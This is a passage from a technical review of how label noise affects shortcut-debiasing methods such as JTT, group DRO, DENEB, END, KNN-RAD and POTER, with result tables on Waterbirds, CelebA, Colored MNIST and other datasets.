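Without upweighting, the color predicts the label almost as well as the digit does, and it is easier to learn. With an upweighting factor of 50, both are weak predictors, but the digit is right 1.5 times as often as the color. The wrong labels make the second training set very noisy, but they make both the color and the digit less predictive, while the conflicting images make only the color less predictive.

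JTT did not gain on Corrupted CIFAR-10, which has the same number of classes and the same noise. Photographs of objects are much harder to classify than digits, so the identification model probably also misclassified many ordinary images, and the final model may have been unable to learn the objects from such noisy data.

Ahn and Yun also added 10% label noise to two datasets of ordinary photographs. On BAR, which shows actions such as climbing in typical surroundings, the debiasing methods scored between 53.6% and 55.8%, about the same as ordinary training at 54.4%. On BFFHQ, where the task is to classify the gender of a face and age is the shortcut, ordinary training reached 71.4%, JTT 70.2% and Learning from Failure only 54.4%. BFFHQ has two classes, so only about 5% of its labels were wrong.

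### Cleaning the labels first

Ahn and Yun tried removing the wrong labels before looking for minority examples. They tested several cleaning methods, including AUM, Co-teaching (two networks that choose low-loss examples for each other) and DivideMix, which splits the data by loss and treats the high-loss part as unlabeled. The data started with nearly 5,000 wrong labels. Almost all the methods removed nearly all of them, but they also removed correctly labeled conflicting examples.

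The methods made this mistake because they treated difficulty as a sign of a wrong label. To confirm this, Ahn and Yun used the true group information to give every conflicting example 50 times the usual weight during cleaning. The networks then learned those examples easily, and the methods kept them while still discarding wrong labels. This procedure can't be used in practice because it requires already knowing which examples conflict with the shortcut, which is what the flag is meant to identify.

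Losing conflicting examples reduced accuracy, as expected. With 1% conflicting examples and 10% noise on Colored MNIST, AUM reached 23.9% and DivideMix 20.5%, compared with 39.2% for ordinary training. Generalized cross-entropy had the lowest accuracy, 19.5%, which is unsurprising because Learning from Failure uses the same loss to make its first network rely on the shortcut. Of the seven noise-robust methods, only Co-teaching beat ordinary training, with 41.9%.

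With 5% conflicting examples and 50% noise, Co-teaching rose to 76.6% and generalized cross-entropy to 73.5%, both above the 70.1% of ordinary training. AUM and DivideMix still did much worse than ordinary training. Cleaning can therefore help when wrong labels are very common and conflicting examples aren't too rare, but the choice of method matters greatly.

### Damage that doesn't come from the flags

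Jo and colleagues flipped training labels to the other class at rates of up to 30%, so here the stated rate is the actual share of labels changed. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The JTT figures come from experiments by Oh and colleagues.

| Dataset and method | No noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| Waterbirds, AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
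| Waterbirds, JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| CelebA, group DRO | 89.3% | 66.9% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| CelebA, AFR | 80.9% | 69.4% | 67.7% | 58.8% |
| CelebA, JTT | 82.2% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 15.1% |
| CivilComments, group DRO | 69.0% | 57.6% | 57.2% | 50.1% |
| CivilComments, AFR | 66.2% | 64.6% | 65.4% | 63.3% |

JTT's 2.7% on Waterbirds is far below chance for two classes, so the model must mislabel nearly every image in some group. Upweighting should cause this reversal once the factor exceeds (1 − n)/n, where n is the noise rate. That threshold is 9 at 10% noise and 2.3 at 30%. It is idealized and not exact, since JTT still reached 74.8% on CelebA at 10% noise. The tuned factor may have been small there, or the error set may have contained only some of the wrong labels. At 20% noise, the CelebA result varied by 36 points around its mean, so the reversal probably didn't occur in some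 runs.

Group DRO lost 38 points on Waterbirds. It doesn't guess which images belong to the minority, so wrong guesses can't be the cause. How wrong labels harm it depends on whether the groups are defined before or after the labels are corrupted.

If the groups use the corrupted labels, 10% noise leaves about 50 real waterbirds in the group "waterbirds on land" and adds about 350 landbirds. Group DRO then has to keep the loss low both in that group and among the 3,148 correctly labeled landbirds on land, even though the two groups contain the same kind of picture with opposite labels. For a model that recognizes every bird but doesn't memorize images, the best compromise is to give landbirds on land about a 48% probability of being waterbirds, so small differences between photographs would decide the prediction. At 30% noise, Group DRO's accuracy is between 50% and 55% on all three datasets,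 as one would expect from this near-tie.

If the groups use the original labels, each has the same noise rate, and the compromise disappears. But about 6 of the 56 waterbirds on land would still have wrong labels. If the two land groups had equal total weight, each of those images would count 62 times as much as a landbird on land. A large network can lower the group's loss by memorizing the mislabeled images, which doesn't help it recognize new waterbirds.

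The same problem would affect methods that infer the groups and then apply group DRO. Jo and colleagues mention GIC as one of these, so it would have the problem even if it inferred every background correctly.

AFR barely declined on CivilComments, which Jo and colleagues attribute to tuning. Putting large weights on high-loss comments hurt validation accuracy, so the search chose nearly uniform weights. With these weights, AFR made almost no use of its flag, so the noise had little effect. It relied mostly on class balancing, which works well on CivilComments because toxic comments are rare in every identity group.

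### Noise and ordinary training

These comparisons don't include ordinary training on the corrupted labels, which the noise could also have made worse. In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) prove that label noise can push ordinary training toward a shortcut. Their theorem concerns a linear classifier with far more input features, most of them irrelevant, than training examples, so that it can memorize any image.

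Such a classifier can fit the training data in two ways. It can use the core feature and memorize the images with wrong labels, or use the shortcut and memorize the images whose recorded label disagrees with it. For the 4,795 images in Waterbirds, with 5% conflicting, the numbers to memorize would be:

| Noise rate | With the core feature | With the shortcut | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 240 | 240 |
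| 10% | 480 | 671 | 192 |
| 30% | 1,439 | 1,534 | 96 |

In general, for N examples with a conflicting share a, the difference is N·a(1 − 2n). Gradient descent tends toward the solution with the smallest weights, and memorizing an image adds to the weights. Qiao and Low show that the shortcut solution is, with high probability, no larger than the core solution if

$$\|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 - \|w_{\text{shortcut}}\|^2 \;\ge\; N a\,(1-2n)\,C$$

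The left side is the extra weight that the core feature requires, and C is the average weight needed to memorize one image. More noise lowers the right side, so the model learns the shortcut more readily. In the paper's simulations, noise raised the error on the minority group much more than on the majority. Without noise, the shortcut solution was larger than the core solution, but it tended to become smaller as noise increased.

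Qiao and Low also find that some robust objectives, including group DRO, resist label noise better than ordinary training on artificial data. This finding can be consistent with group DRO's 38-point drop because the two papers use different baselines. Jo and colleagues compare group DRO with its own noise-free result, whereas Qiao and Low compare it with ordinary training under the same noise. Group DRO could lose 38 points and still do better than ordinary training if ordinary training lost more.

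On noisy real-world data with pretrained models, Qiao and Low found no clear evidence that the robust methods do better than ordinary training. They suspect that ordinary training relies less on shortcuts in practice than the theory suggests.

### A collapse at 1% noise

Much less noise can still sharply lower a method's accuracy. In *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Duboudin, Dellandréa and colleagues (2023) colored every MNIST digit according to its class and replaced 1% of the labels with random ones. Learning from Failure reached 63.9% test accuracy, while ordinary training reached 99.2%, JTT 99.3% and Disen 99.1%. The test labels had the same noise, so a perfect classifier would score only about 99.1%.

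Learning from Failure collapsed after a few iterations and never recovered, which its weighting formula can explain. This dataset has no conflicting images, so the images on which the first network has a high loss are mostly mislabeled. If both networks have a loss of 0.01 on a correctly labeled image, the image's weight is 0.5. If the second network gets worse and its loss rises to 1, the weight drops to 0.01. The images that could correct the second network therefore lose influence as it gets worse. In JTT, by contrast, every unflagged image keeps a weight of 1.

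JTT's success here provides little evidence about shortcuts, because the test digits had the same colors as the training digits. A model that used only color would have scored almost perfectly.

### Random labels that help

*Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation* (Seo, Lee and Han, 2022) adds label noise to weaken shortcuts. The noise raised the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training from 53.2% to 66.9% for hair color in CelebA, and from 52.3% to 58.2% on Waterbirds. With group DRO, accuracy rose from 77.6% to 84.0% on CelebA but fell from 72.4% to 70.6% on Waterbirds.

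Seo and colleagues draw new random errors for every mini-batch. At a noise rate of 10%, an image has its correct label about 45 times in 50 epochs, so the network can't memorize a fixed wrong label. For two classes, the average loss on an image is:

$$(1-\rho)\,\ell(f(x),y) + \rho\,\ell(f(x),\text{other class})$$

Here ρ is the noise rate. This loss is lowest when the model gives the correct label a probability of 1 − ρ. With ρ = 10%, an image therefore stops pushing the model further once its correct label has a probability of 0.90. At epoch 1, the mallard (probability 0.80) would push with a force of 0.10 instead of 0.20, and the gull (0.20) with a force of 0.70 instead of 0.80. The gull's push would then be seven times as strong as the mallard's, instead of four times.

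Seo and colleagues argue that a shortcut's link to the label is more sensitive to noise than the true feature's link. Too much noise reduced the benefit, and worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell to 60.6% at a noise rate of 40%. These results do not contradict the theorem about memorization, which concerns fixed errors. They also do not show that flagging works despite wrong labels, because this method has no flagged set that wrong labels could contaminate.

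### The noise built into Colored MNIST

JTT also seems to tolerate noise in a two-class version of Colored MNIST, where 25% of the labels are deliberately wrong. Jo and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 67.3% for JTT and 3.4% for ordinary training. A model that recognized every digit would score about 75%, so JTT comes fairly close to that limit.

This result depends on how the digits get their colors. If color followed the true class, wrong labels would be concentrated among the images that seem to conflict with the shortcut, but if it followed the corrupted label, they would be equally common among those images and the rest.

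The published accuracies suggest that color follows the corrupted label rather than the true class. If color followed the true class and the test labels were then flipped at random, any prediction based on digit and color would be right at least 25% of the time, because a quarter of the labels are flipped. Yet ordinary training averaged only 12.9%. The test labels do appear to be noisy, since the best methods stay near 75%, while Jo and colleagues' method reached 98.4% once they removed the noise.

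Color disagrees with the label for 20% of the training images. When color follows the corrupted label, a model that uses only color flags exactly those images, and 75% of them have correct labels. Upweighting them by any factor leaves the overall noise rate at 25%. If color followed the true class instead, only 43% of the flagged images would be correctly labeled and have a color that conflicts with their class. JTT's 67.3% is therefore weak evidence about ordinary annotation errors, which occur after the picture already has its background.

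### Random errors and real ones

Estimates of real label error rates vary widely. Duboudin and colleagues cite an average of 3.3% for common image datasets, and Oh and colleagues cite rates of up to 40% for images labeled by people. If a model uses only the background and 5% of examples are conflicting, purity would be 61% at the lower rate and 7% at the higher one. An experiment with 10% or 30% injected noise can't show which rate applies to a new dataset.

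Random flips also differ from annotators' mistakes, which may depend on the background. Someone who glances at a gull in a forest might call it a landbird because of the trees, and error-based flags miss such mistakes. If 1% of all labels were wrong in this way and 5% of the examples conflicted with the shortcut, the flagged set would lose a fifth of the conflicting examples but gain no mislabeled ones. Symmetric noise at the same rate would remove only 1% of the conflicting examples but lower the set's purity to 84%.

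A randomly flipped label is also likely to belong to a clear photograph, such as one of an obvious mallard, where the error is easier to detect. People make more mistakes on blurred, distant or unusual birds, where even a correct label would have a high loss. Cleaning methods that remove nearly all the injected errors may therefore miss many real ones. Flipping a label also doesn't make a picture ambiguous, so these experiments can't show what happens when many flagged examples have no clear answer.

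Jo and colleagues' main experiments also keep the validation labels clean, which allowed tuning to reduce AFR's weights on CivilComments. Outside such experiments, the validation labels may contain the same mistakes as the training labels, as they probably do in Waterbirds. Tuning then protects less against those mistakes.

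## Methods that separate minority examples from label errors

A model that relies on backgrounds has a high loss on both a gull in a forest correctly labeled "waterbird" and a meadowlark in a forest mislabeled "waterbird". Separating them takes information beyond the loss. One option is to ignore the recorded label and measure only how uncertain the model's prediction is. Other methods compare an image with the rest of its class, its nearest neighbors, or a small set of images with checked labels and groups. Second-split forgetting doesn't help here, because the model forgets both images early.

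### Entropy in place of loss

Ahn and Yun call their method DENEB, short for "denoising after entropy-based debiasing". It has three stages:

1. Train a biased network on all the data for 5 or 10 epochs. After that, at the start of every epoch, fit a mixture of bell curves to the losses and train only on the examples that probably belong to the low-loss part.
2. Calculate the entropy of this network's prediction for every training example.
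3. Train the final network on batches in which each example appears with a probability proportional to its entropy, using a method that tolerates wrong labels.

The first stage uses losses to leave out both conflicting and mislabeled examples, so it doesn't have to tell them apart. The biased network then learns mainly from consistent examples with correct labels.

Entropy is highest when the network gives every class the same probability. If z_c is the network's score for class c, then:

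$$H(x) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c \qquad\qquad p_c = \frac{e^{z_c/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ controls how extreme the probabilities are.

Suppose the background shifts the biased network's log-odds by 2 and the bird shifts them by 1. For a landbird on land, both shifts favor "landbird" and add up to 3, so the network gives "landbird" a probability of 0.95, and the entropy is 0.19. For the gull in the forest, the shifts partly cancel and leave 1 in favor of "landbird", which gives a probability of 0.73 and an entropy of 0.58. The mislabeled meadowlark is a landbird on land, so its entropy is 0.19 regardless of its label.

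If 5% of examples are conflicting, sampling by these entropies would raise their share of each batch to 14%. At τ = 0.5, their share would be 53%, because a lower temperature widens the gap between the two entropies. If the network had learned only backgrounds, their share would stay at 5%.

Conflicting images with wrong labels also have high entropy, so the final network still trains on some label errors. But under symmetric noise, the sampling doesn't increase their share. If 10% of all labels are wrong, about 10% of the labels in each batch will be wrong. Upweighting a background-only model's error set by a factor of 20 would raise that share to about 52%.

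Entropy sampling comes before the noise-tolerant method because methods that clean labels first tend to discard conflicting examples along with the mislabeled ones. After the sampling, conflicting examples are common enough for the network to learn them easily, and the noise-tolerant method no longer treats them as errors. Ahn and Yun mostly use generalized cross-entropy (GCE) for the noise-tolerant step. The table compares GCE with and without entropy sampling.

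| Dataset | Conflicting share, stated noise rate | Ordinary training | GCE alone | DENEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 1%, 10% | 39.2% | 19.5% | 91.8% |
| Colored MNIST | 5%, 50% | 70.1% | 73.5% | 94.6% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1%, 10% | 25.4% | 25.0% | 26.1% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5%, 50% | 31.9% | 30.7% | 35.3% |
| BAR (actions) | not stated, 10% | 54.4% | 56.4% | 62.3% |
| BFFHQ (faces) | not stated, 10% | 71.4% | 68.5% | 75.2% |

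The same loss that scored 19.5% on Colored MNIST scored 91.8% when the batches contained enough conflicting digits. Ahn and Yun also combined the weights from other debiasing methods with several noise-tolerant methods on this dataset, and the entropy weights did best in every combination. They tuned DENEB and the other methods on corrupted data, so DENEB used no clean or group labels. That makes the result more impressive, since using the shortcut mostly improves a model's score on such a validation set.

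On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% conflicting images, DENEB's lead of 0.6 points over ordinary training is within the variation between runs. Entropy is high for any image the network classifies with low confidence. Because the photographs in this dataset are small and distorted, these probably include many shortcut-consistent images. Images of ambiguous or partly hidden objects could also get a high sampling probability. This is less of a problem on Colored MNIST because few digits are hard to read.

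The search selected a temperature of 10, the highest value tested, for both versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10, compared with 1 and 2 for Colored MNIST. In the example with the two birds, a temperature of 10 would make the entropies almost equal and leave the conflicting share at 5.1%. That setting may therefore have nearly switched off entropy sampling on the harder dataset. But a network with very large scores would still produce uneven entropies at that temperature.

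### Uncertainty from several snapshots

Oh and colleagues also select by entropy, in a method they call END (entropy-based debiasing). To state their entropy theorem for linear models precisely, they give each example a support score, which adds up the features that point to its true class and subtracts those that point to the other. For any small ε, if the fraction θ is small enough and there are enough features, then:

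$$P(\text{support in the lowest } \varepsilon \text{ of its class} \mid \text{entropy in the top } \theta) \;\ge\; 1-\varepsilon$$

Most examples have many features that point to the right class, so the model is confident about them. Its predictions are uncertain only when an unusual number of features point to the wrong class. Oh and colleagues calculate the model's weights exactly and find that symmetric label noise at rate n multiplies every weight by 1 − 2n. This makes the model less confident about every example but doesn't change their order by entropy.

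The theorem does not distinguish shortcut features from core features. A puffin seen from behind, with most of its distinctive features hidden, would have low support, just as a gull in a forest would. So the theorem shows that entropy can be insensitive to label noise, but not that it selects minority examples in particular.

To keep a large network from memorizing wrong labels and becoming overconfident, END changes the identification model in several ways:

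- It replaces cross-entropy with the mean absolute error, which is 2 − 2p when the recorded label has probability p. Apart from a constant factor, this is GCE with q = 1, so an example with p = 0.10 has only a tenth of its usual influence relative to cross-entropy.
- It adds a penalty for confident predictions.
- It adds random noise to every update, saves the network at regular intervals and averages the predictions of these snapshots. When the snapshots disagree about an image, the average is less certain.

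END then fits a gamma distribution to the entropies, selects the examples in its upper tail and repeats them in the training set. It trains the final model on this set with ordinary ERM, without protection against wrong labels.

The table gives worst-group accuracy at different rates of symmetric noise. SSA (Spread Spurious Attribute) uses a limited number of group labels to predict the rest and then applies group DRO.

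| Dataset and method | No noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary training | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| Waterbirds, SSA | 88.7% | 87.2% | 80.3% | 74.7% |
| Waterbirds, END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| CelebA, ordinary training | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| CelebA, SSA | 89.9% | 73.5% | 67.4% | 63.2% |
| CelebA, END | 82.6% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 77.8% |

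END hardly declines as noise increases, but it starts from a lower level than SSA and is still 3 points behind it on Waterbirds at 10% noise. Whether END is the better choice depends on the noise rate, which a user often doesn't know.

On Waterbirds with 30% label noise, at most 30% of the images that END selected came from the minority groups. If wrong labels were as common among these images as elsewhere, at most 21% of the selected set consisted of correctly labeled minority images. This is still about twice the 11% that would be in the error set of a model that uses only the background, at the same noise rate.

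Oh and colleagues also tested END on data with natural errors. The task was to predict how strongly drug molecules bind to proteins, and the measurements vary between laboratories. A model can take a shortcut and predict fairly well from the drug alone or the protein alone. On the Davis dataset, the worst group's mean squared error was 0.86 with ordinary training, 0.79 with END and 1.20 with a method that repeats the examples with the highest loss. END's advantage over ordinary training is smaller than the variation between runs, but the harm from repeating high-loss examples is clearer and is consistent with the results with injected noise.

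### Leaving outliers out of the error set

A simpler approach keeps JTT and edits its error set. Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, remove the misclassified examples that lie unusually far from the rest of their recorded class. They describe each example by a vector x, the activations in the network's second-to-last layer, and calculate its Mahalanobis distance from the class average:

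$$M(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu_y)^\top \Sigma_y^{-1}(x-\mu_y)}$$

Here μ_y is the average of class y and Σ_y describes how the class spreads in each direction, so a given distance counts for less in directions where the class varies a lot. If the network recognizes a mislabeled example's true class, the example should be an outlier in its labeled class, because it lies among the members of its true class.

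Chen and colleagues use a chi-squared test with a significance level of 0.001 to decide which distances are too large. The degrees of freedom normally equal the number of dimensions of x, but they treat the degrees of freedom as a setting and choose among 4, 5 and 6 by worst-group validation accuracy. The significance level therefore can't be read as the share of good examples that the test would wrongly remove.

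They tested the method on two text datasets, FEVER and MultiNLI, in which negation words are the shortcut. In FEVER, 86% of the claims with a negation word are labeled "refuted". The worst groups are supported claims with a negation word in FEVER and "neither" pairs with a negation word in MultiNLI.

| Method | FEVER, average | FEVER, worst group | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
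| Ordinary training | 87.8% | 48.6% | 84.9% | 72.0% |
| JTT | 86.8% | 50.5% | 83.0% | 75.5% |
| JTT without outliers | 87.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% | 77.3% |

Removing outliers raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by 1.8 points and average accuracy on FEVER by 0.6 points, both statistically significant. Chen and colleagues reused their FEVER settings for MultiNLI, so the gain there doesn't come from tuning on MultiNLI's own test groups. FEVER's worst group didn't improve, but that group has only about 60 test claims, so a real change of a few points would be hard to detect.

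They also read samples of 100 outliers and 100 other examples from each dataset. In FEVER, 24 of the outliers had wrong labels, compared with 1 of the other examples. In MultiNLI, the counts were 10 and 4. Outliers were more often mislabeled, but Chen and colleagues found no annotation error in most of them. The method removed 2,077 examples from the FEVER error set and 1,821 from the MultiNLI error set. At the sampled rates, about 500 and 180 of these would be label errors.

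Some of the rest could be the examples that JTT is supposed to find. A network that relies on backgrounds represents the gull in the forest like a landbird, so the gull is also far from the average waterbird. On FEVER, most of the outliers came from the "supported" class, which contains the worst group. That might help explain why the group didn't improve, but Chen and colleagues didn't check how many of the removed claims were valid exceptions to the shortcut.

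The pattern on MultiNLI is also hard to explain as a simple cleaning effect, because few or none of the removed pairs came from the group that improved. Most were labeled "entailment", and Chen and colleagues suggest that these pairs had distorted the boundaries between classes.

A mistaken removal does less harm here than in ordinary data cleaning. In Chen and colleagues' formula, an outlier loses its extra weight but stays in the training set with a weight of 1, so the final model would still train on the gull.

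### Correcting labels by a vote of neighbors

The team that proposed RAD returned to the problem of wrong class labels in a later paper. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, try to repair the labels before RAD uses them. Their method, KNN-RAD, works as follows:

1. Use a trained network to turn each example into a feature vector.
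2. Find the k examples with the most similar vectors, and replace the example's label with the majority label among them.
3. Run RAD on the corrected labels, which retrains only the last layer of the network.

Neighbor voting works when the classes form tight, separate clusters. If all of an example's neighbors belong to its true class and 30% of labels are wrong at random, a vote of 11 neighbors gives the wrong answer about 8% of the time, and a vote of 51 less than 1% of the time. Consistent with this, Stromberg and colleagues found that noisier labels require more neighbors. On Colored MNIST, however, each class forms several small clusters, some of them close to the other class, and using many neighbors spreads wrong labels. They also note that a small cluster with many errors can remain uncorrected.

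The next table gives worst-group accuracy under symmetric label noise. Stromberg and colleagues took feature vectors from a network trained on clean labels and added noise only to the data used to train the last layer. Jo and colleagues reran KNN-RAD with label noise throughout training.

| Dataset and method | No noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, RAD without correction | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
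| Waterbirds, KNN-RAD, clean network | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |
| Waterbirds, KNN-RAD, noise throughout | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| CelebA, RAD without correction | 83.9% | 81.8% | 0% | 0% |
| CelebA, KNN-RAD, clean network | 83.9% | 83.2% | 82.3% | 79.5% |
| CelebA, KNN-RAD, noise throughout | 83.9% | 80.0% | 78.1% | 70.2% |

The correction works very well with a clean network. At 30% noise on Waterbirds, KNN-RAD did better than two last-layer methods that balanced the data using the true groups but didn't correct the labels. Those two methods reached 84.8% and 78.1%.

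The 68.9% figure is more relevant to someone whose whole dataset has noisy labels. The 18-point difference probably arises because a network trained on wrong labels produces less tidy clusters, so an example's neighbors are less likely to share its true class. Stromberg and colleagues cite research suggesting that label noise does fairly little harm to feature vectors, but the rerun suggests that the harm is large enough to matter here. At 30% noise, KNN-RAD with noise throughout still did much better than RAD without correction, even though RAD used a network trained on clean labels.

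The vote can't repair wrong background annotations in the same way. Networks trained to recognize classes tend to group examples by class, but nothing makes them form an equally clear cluster for each background.

### Weighting by a checked reference set

POTER, the method of Jo and colleagues, sets its weights by comparing the training images with a reference set, without using losses or errors. The reference set is a small collection of validation images with known classes and groups. For the standard Waterbirds test, it contains 599 images, 466 of landbirds on water and 133 of waterbirds on land.

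The comparison uses optimal transport, which measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another. It works as if every training image held an equal amount of sand and every reference image had a hole of fixed size. All the sand has to go into the holes, and moving it takes more work the less two images resemble each other. Sand can only move between images with the same recorded class. Optimal transport finds the plan that takes the least total work.

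For each training image, POTER then calculates f, a measure of how the total cost would change if that image held slightly more sand. Images with a low f get more weight in training:

$$w_i \propto e^{-f_i/\kappa}$$

The constant κ controls how uneven the weights are. The transport cost depends on feature vectors from a network that Jo and colleagues didn't train on the task. For images, they use a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a general image collection, and for text, they use BERT. They solve the transport problem separately for each class, balance the total weight of the classes and cap the largest weights. Then they train a single model by ERM. Calculating f took less than 5 seconds even on the largest dataset.

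A small example shows how this finds underrepresented images. Suppose eight of ten landbirds are in forests and two are on lakes, while the reference set is split evenly. Moving probability mass between a forest and a lake costs 1 per unit, and other moves are free. Lakes start with 20% of the mass and must end with 50%, so 30% has to move from forests to lakes, at a total cost of 0.30. If 1% of the mass started on the lake birds instead of the forest birds, the cost would fall to 0.29, so f is 1 higher for the forest birds. With κ = 0.72, each lake bird would count four times as much as a forest bird, which balances the backgrounds.

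The distance to the nearest reference image wouldn't do this, because all ten birds have a perfect match in the reference set and would get the same weight. Images in a crowded region are harder to place because the holes have limited size. When Jo and colleagues replaced f with the distance to the nearest reference images on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.9% to 76.7%.

Their average weights per group explain the drop. With distance-based weights, landbirds still get 91% of the weight on land backgrounds and waterbirds get 90% on water backgrounds, so the background remains a good shortcut. The transport weights reduce these shares to 66% and 63%.

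Mislabeled images get low weights for another reason. The meadowlark in the forest, recorded as a waterbird, can send its mass only to reference waterbirds, some of which share its background but not its body shape or plumage. The gull in the same forest resembles reference waterbirds in both background and body, so its f should be lower. This requires feature vectors that capture differences between birds as well as backgrounds. ImageNet's classes include dozens of bird species, which probably helps on Waterbirds. For images unlike anything in ImageNet, such as some medical scans, the features might not separate the true classes as well.

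Under symmetric noise on Waterbirds, POTER's worst-group accuracy was 89.4% at 10% noise, 87.9% at 20% and 85.3% at 30%. KNN-RAD reached 68.9% at 30%. On CelebA at 30% noise, POTER reached 78.2% and KNN-RAD reached 70.2%. END's published figure is 77.8%, so the transport weights have no clear advantage over entropy there. On CivilComments at 30% noise, POTER, KNN-RAD and AFR were within half a point of each other.

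For these tests, Jo and colleagues changed the reference set to contain equal numbers of consistent and conflicting images in each class, instead of only conflicting images. They went back to conflicting images alone when they confined the noise to minority groups. A user who doesn't know what kind of noise the data contain would have to choose between the two versions, and the published results don't show how much a wrong choice would hurt performance.

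A small or imperfect reference set can still work. With about 60 reference images instead of 599, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.8%. When 30% of the reference images had wrong class labels, so that about 60% of those labeled "waterbird" were landbirds, it was 82.5%. These experiments didn't corrupt the training labels, so they don't cover the common situation in which both sets contain similar mistakes.

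### Noise confined to minority groups

Symmetric noise is a favorable case for a vote of neighbors. Consider a gull in a forest, and suppose that a share s of its neighbors are other waterbirds on land and the rest are landbirds on land. With symmetric noise at rate n, the share of neighbors labeled "waterbird" is:

$$s(1-n) + (1-s)\,n$$

This is above one half whenever s is above one half and the noise rate is below 50%. Errors among the landbirds partly offset errors among the waterbirds.

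If only the minority has wrong labels, at rate m, the landbirds on land are all correctly labeled and the second term disappears. The vote then gives the right answer only if

$$s > \frac{1}{2(1-m)}$$

At m = 20%, more than 62.5% of the neighbors have to be waterbirds on land, and at 40%, more than 83%. From 50% upward, the majority label would usually be "landbird" even if every neighbor were a waterbird on land. The correction then makes matters worse by changing correct labels to wrong ones. At 60% noise, a vote of 11 such neighbors would be wrong about 75% of the time, and a larger vote would be wrong more often.

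Jo and colleagues ran this test on Waterbirds, with noise in both minority groups, and on CelebA, with noise only among blond men. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Noise within minority groups | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, KNN-RAD | 88.1% | 77.5% | 72.6% | 52.9% | 17.9% | 7.5% |
| Waterbirds, POTER | 90.0% | 89.0% | 86.4% | 84.8% | 82.4% | 78.3% |
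| CelebA, KNN-RAD | 79.4% | 76.9% | 73.3% | 70.4% | 73.0% | 63.7% |
| CelebA, POTER | 90.6% | 88.0% | 87.6% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 84.8% |

KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds falls to 7.5% at a minority noise rate of 60%. At that rate, only 3% of all the training labels are wrong, so someone who checked a random sample might conclude that the dataset was fairly clean.

KNN-RAD declines much less on CelebA, possibly because blond men can have correctly labeled blond women as neighbors. Blond women outnumber blond men 16 to 1 in the CelebA validation set, whereas the Waterbirds validation set has equal numbers of waterbirds on water and on land. This difference would matter if the vote took place among validation images, as it did in Stromberg and colleagues' version.

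The correction step causes the failure, so error-based flags might still work without it. The error set of a background-only model would contain only correctly labeled minority images, though just 40% of the minority would be left to find. Jo and colleagues don't report how JTT or uncorrected RAD performs in this test.

POTER does better because the images that vote in KNN-RAD don't affect its weights. It compares a gull in a forest, mislabeled "landbird", with the reference landbirds, which are all on water in this test. The gull differs from them in both bird type and background, so it gets little weight. The 22 or so waterbirds on land that keep their correct labels resemble the reference waterbirds, so they get a lot of weight.

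POTER needs clean group labels to achieve this robustness. KNN-RAD uses group labels only to choose settings, whereas POTER's reference set gives it examples of correctly labeled minority images. That set has 133 waterbirds on land, six times as many as are correctly labeled in the training set at 60% noise. One could also retrain the last layer directly on this many checked images. When Jo and colleagues compared POTER with last-layer retraining, they retrained only on images from the training set, so it is unclear how much of POTER's advantage comes from transport and how much from the checked images.

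Building such a set also requires knowing the shortcut. The version of POTER without group labels benefited from the balanced backgrounds in Waterbirds' validation set. Jo and colleagues describe validation sets that lack a group entirely as an open problem.

### Information needed and failure cases

| Method | Information it adds | Failure or main risk |
|---|---|---|
| DENEB | How undecided a biased network is; no group labels or clean labels | No clear gain on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% conflicting images; can't work if the network has learned only the shortcut |
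| END | How undecided several snapshots of a noise-tolerant network are | Trails SSA when labels are clean or only slightly noisy; wrong labels stay in the final training set |
| Outlier removal | Distance from the recorded class in the network's features; group labels for tuning | Most sampled outliers were not annotation errors, and some may be valid minority examples |
| KNN-RAD | Labels of the nearest neighbors; group labels for tuning | Loses much of its benefit when the network trains on noisy labels; collapses on Waterbirds when noise is confined to the minority |
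| POTER | A reference set with known classes and groups; features from a pretrained network | Depends on a representative reference set; no solution yet for groups missing from it |
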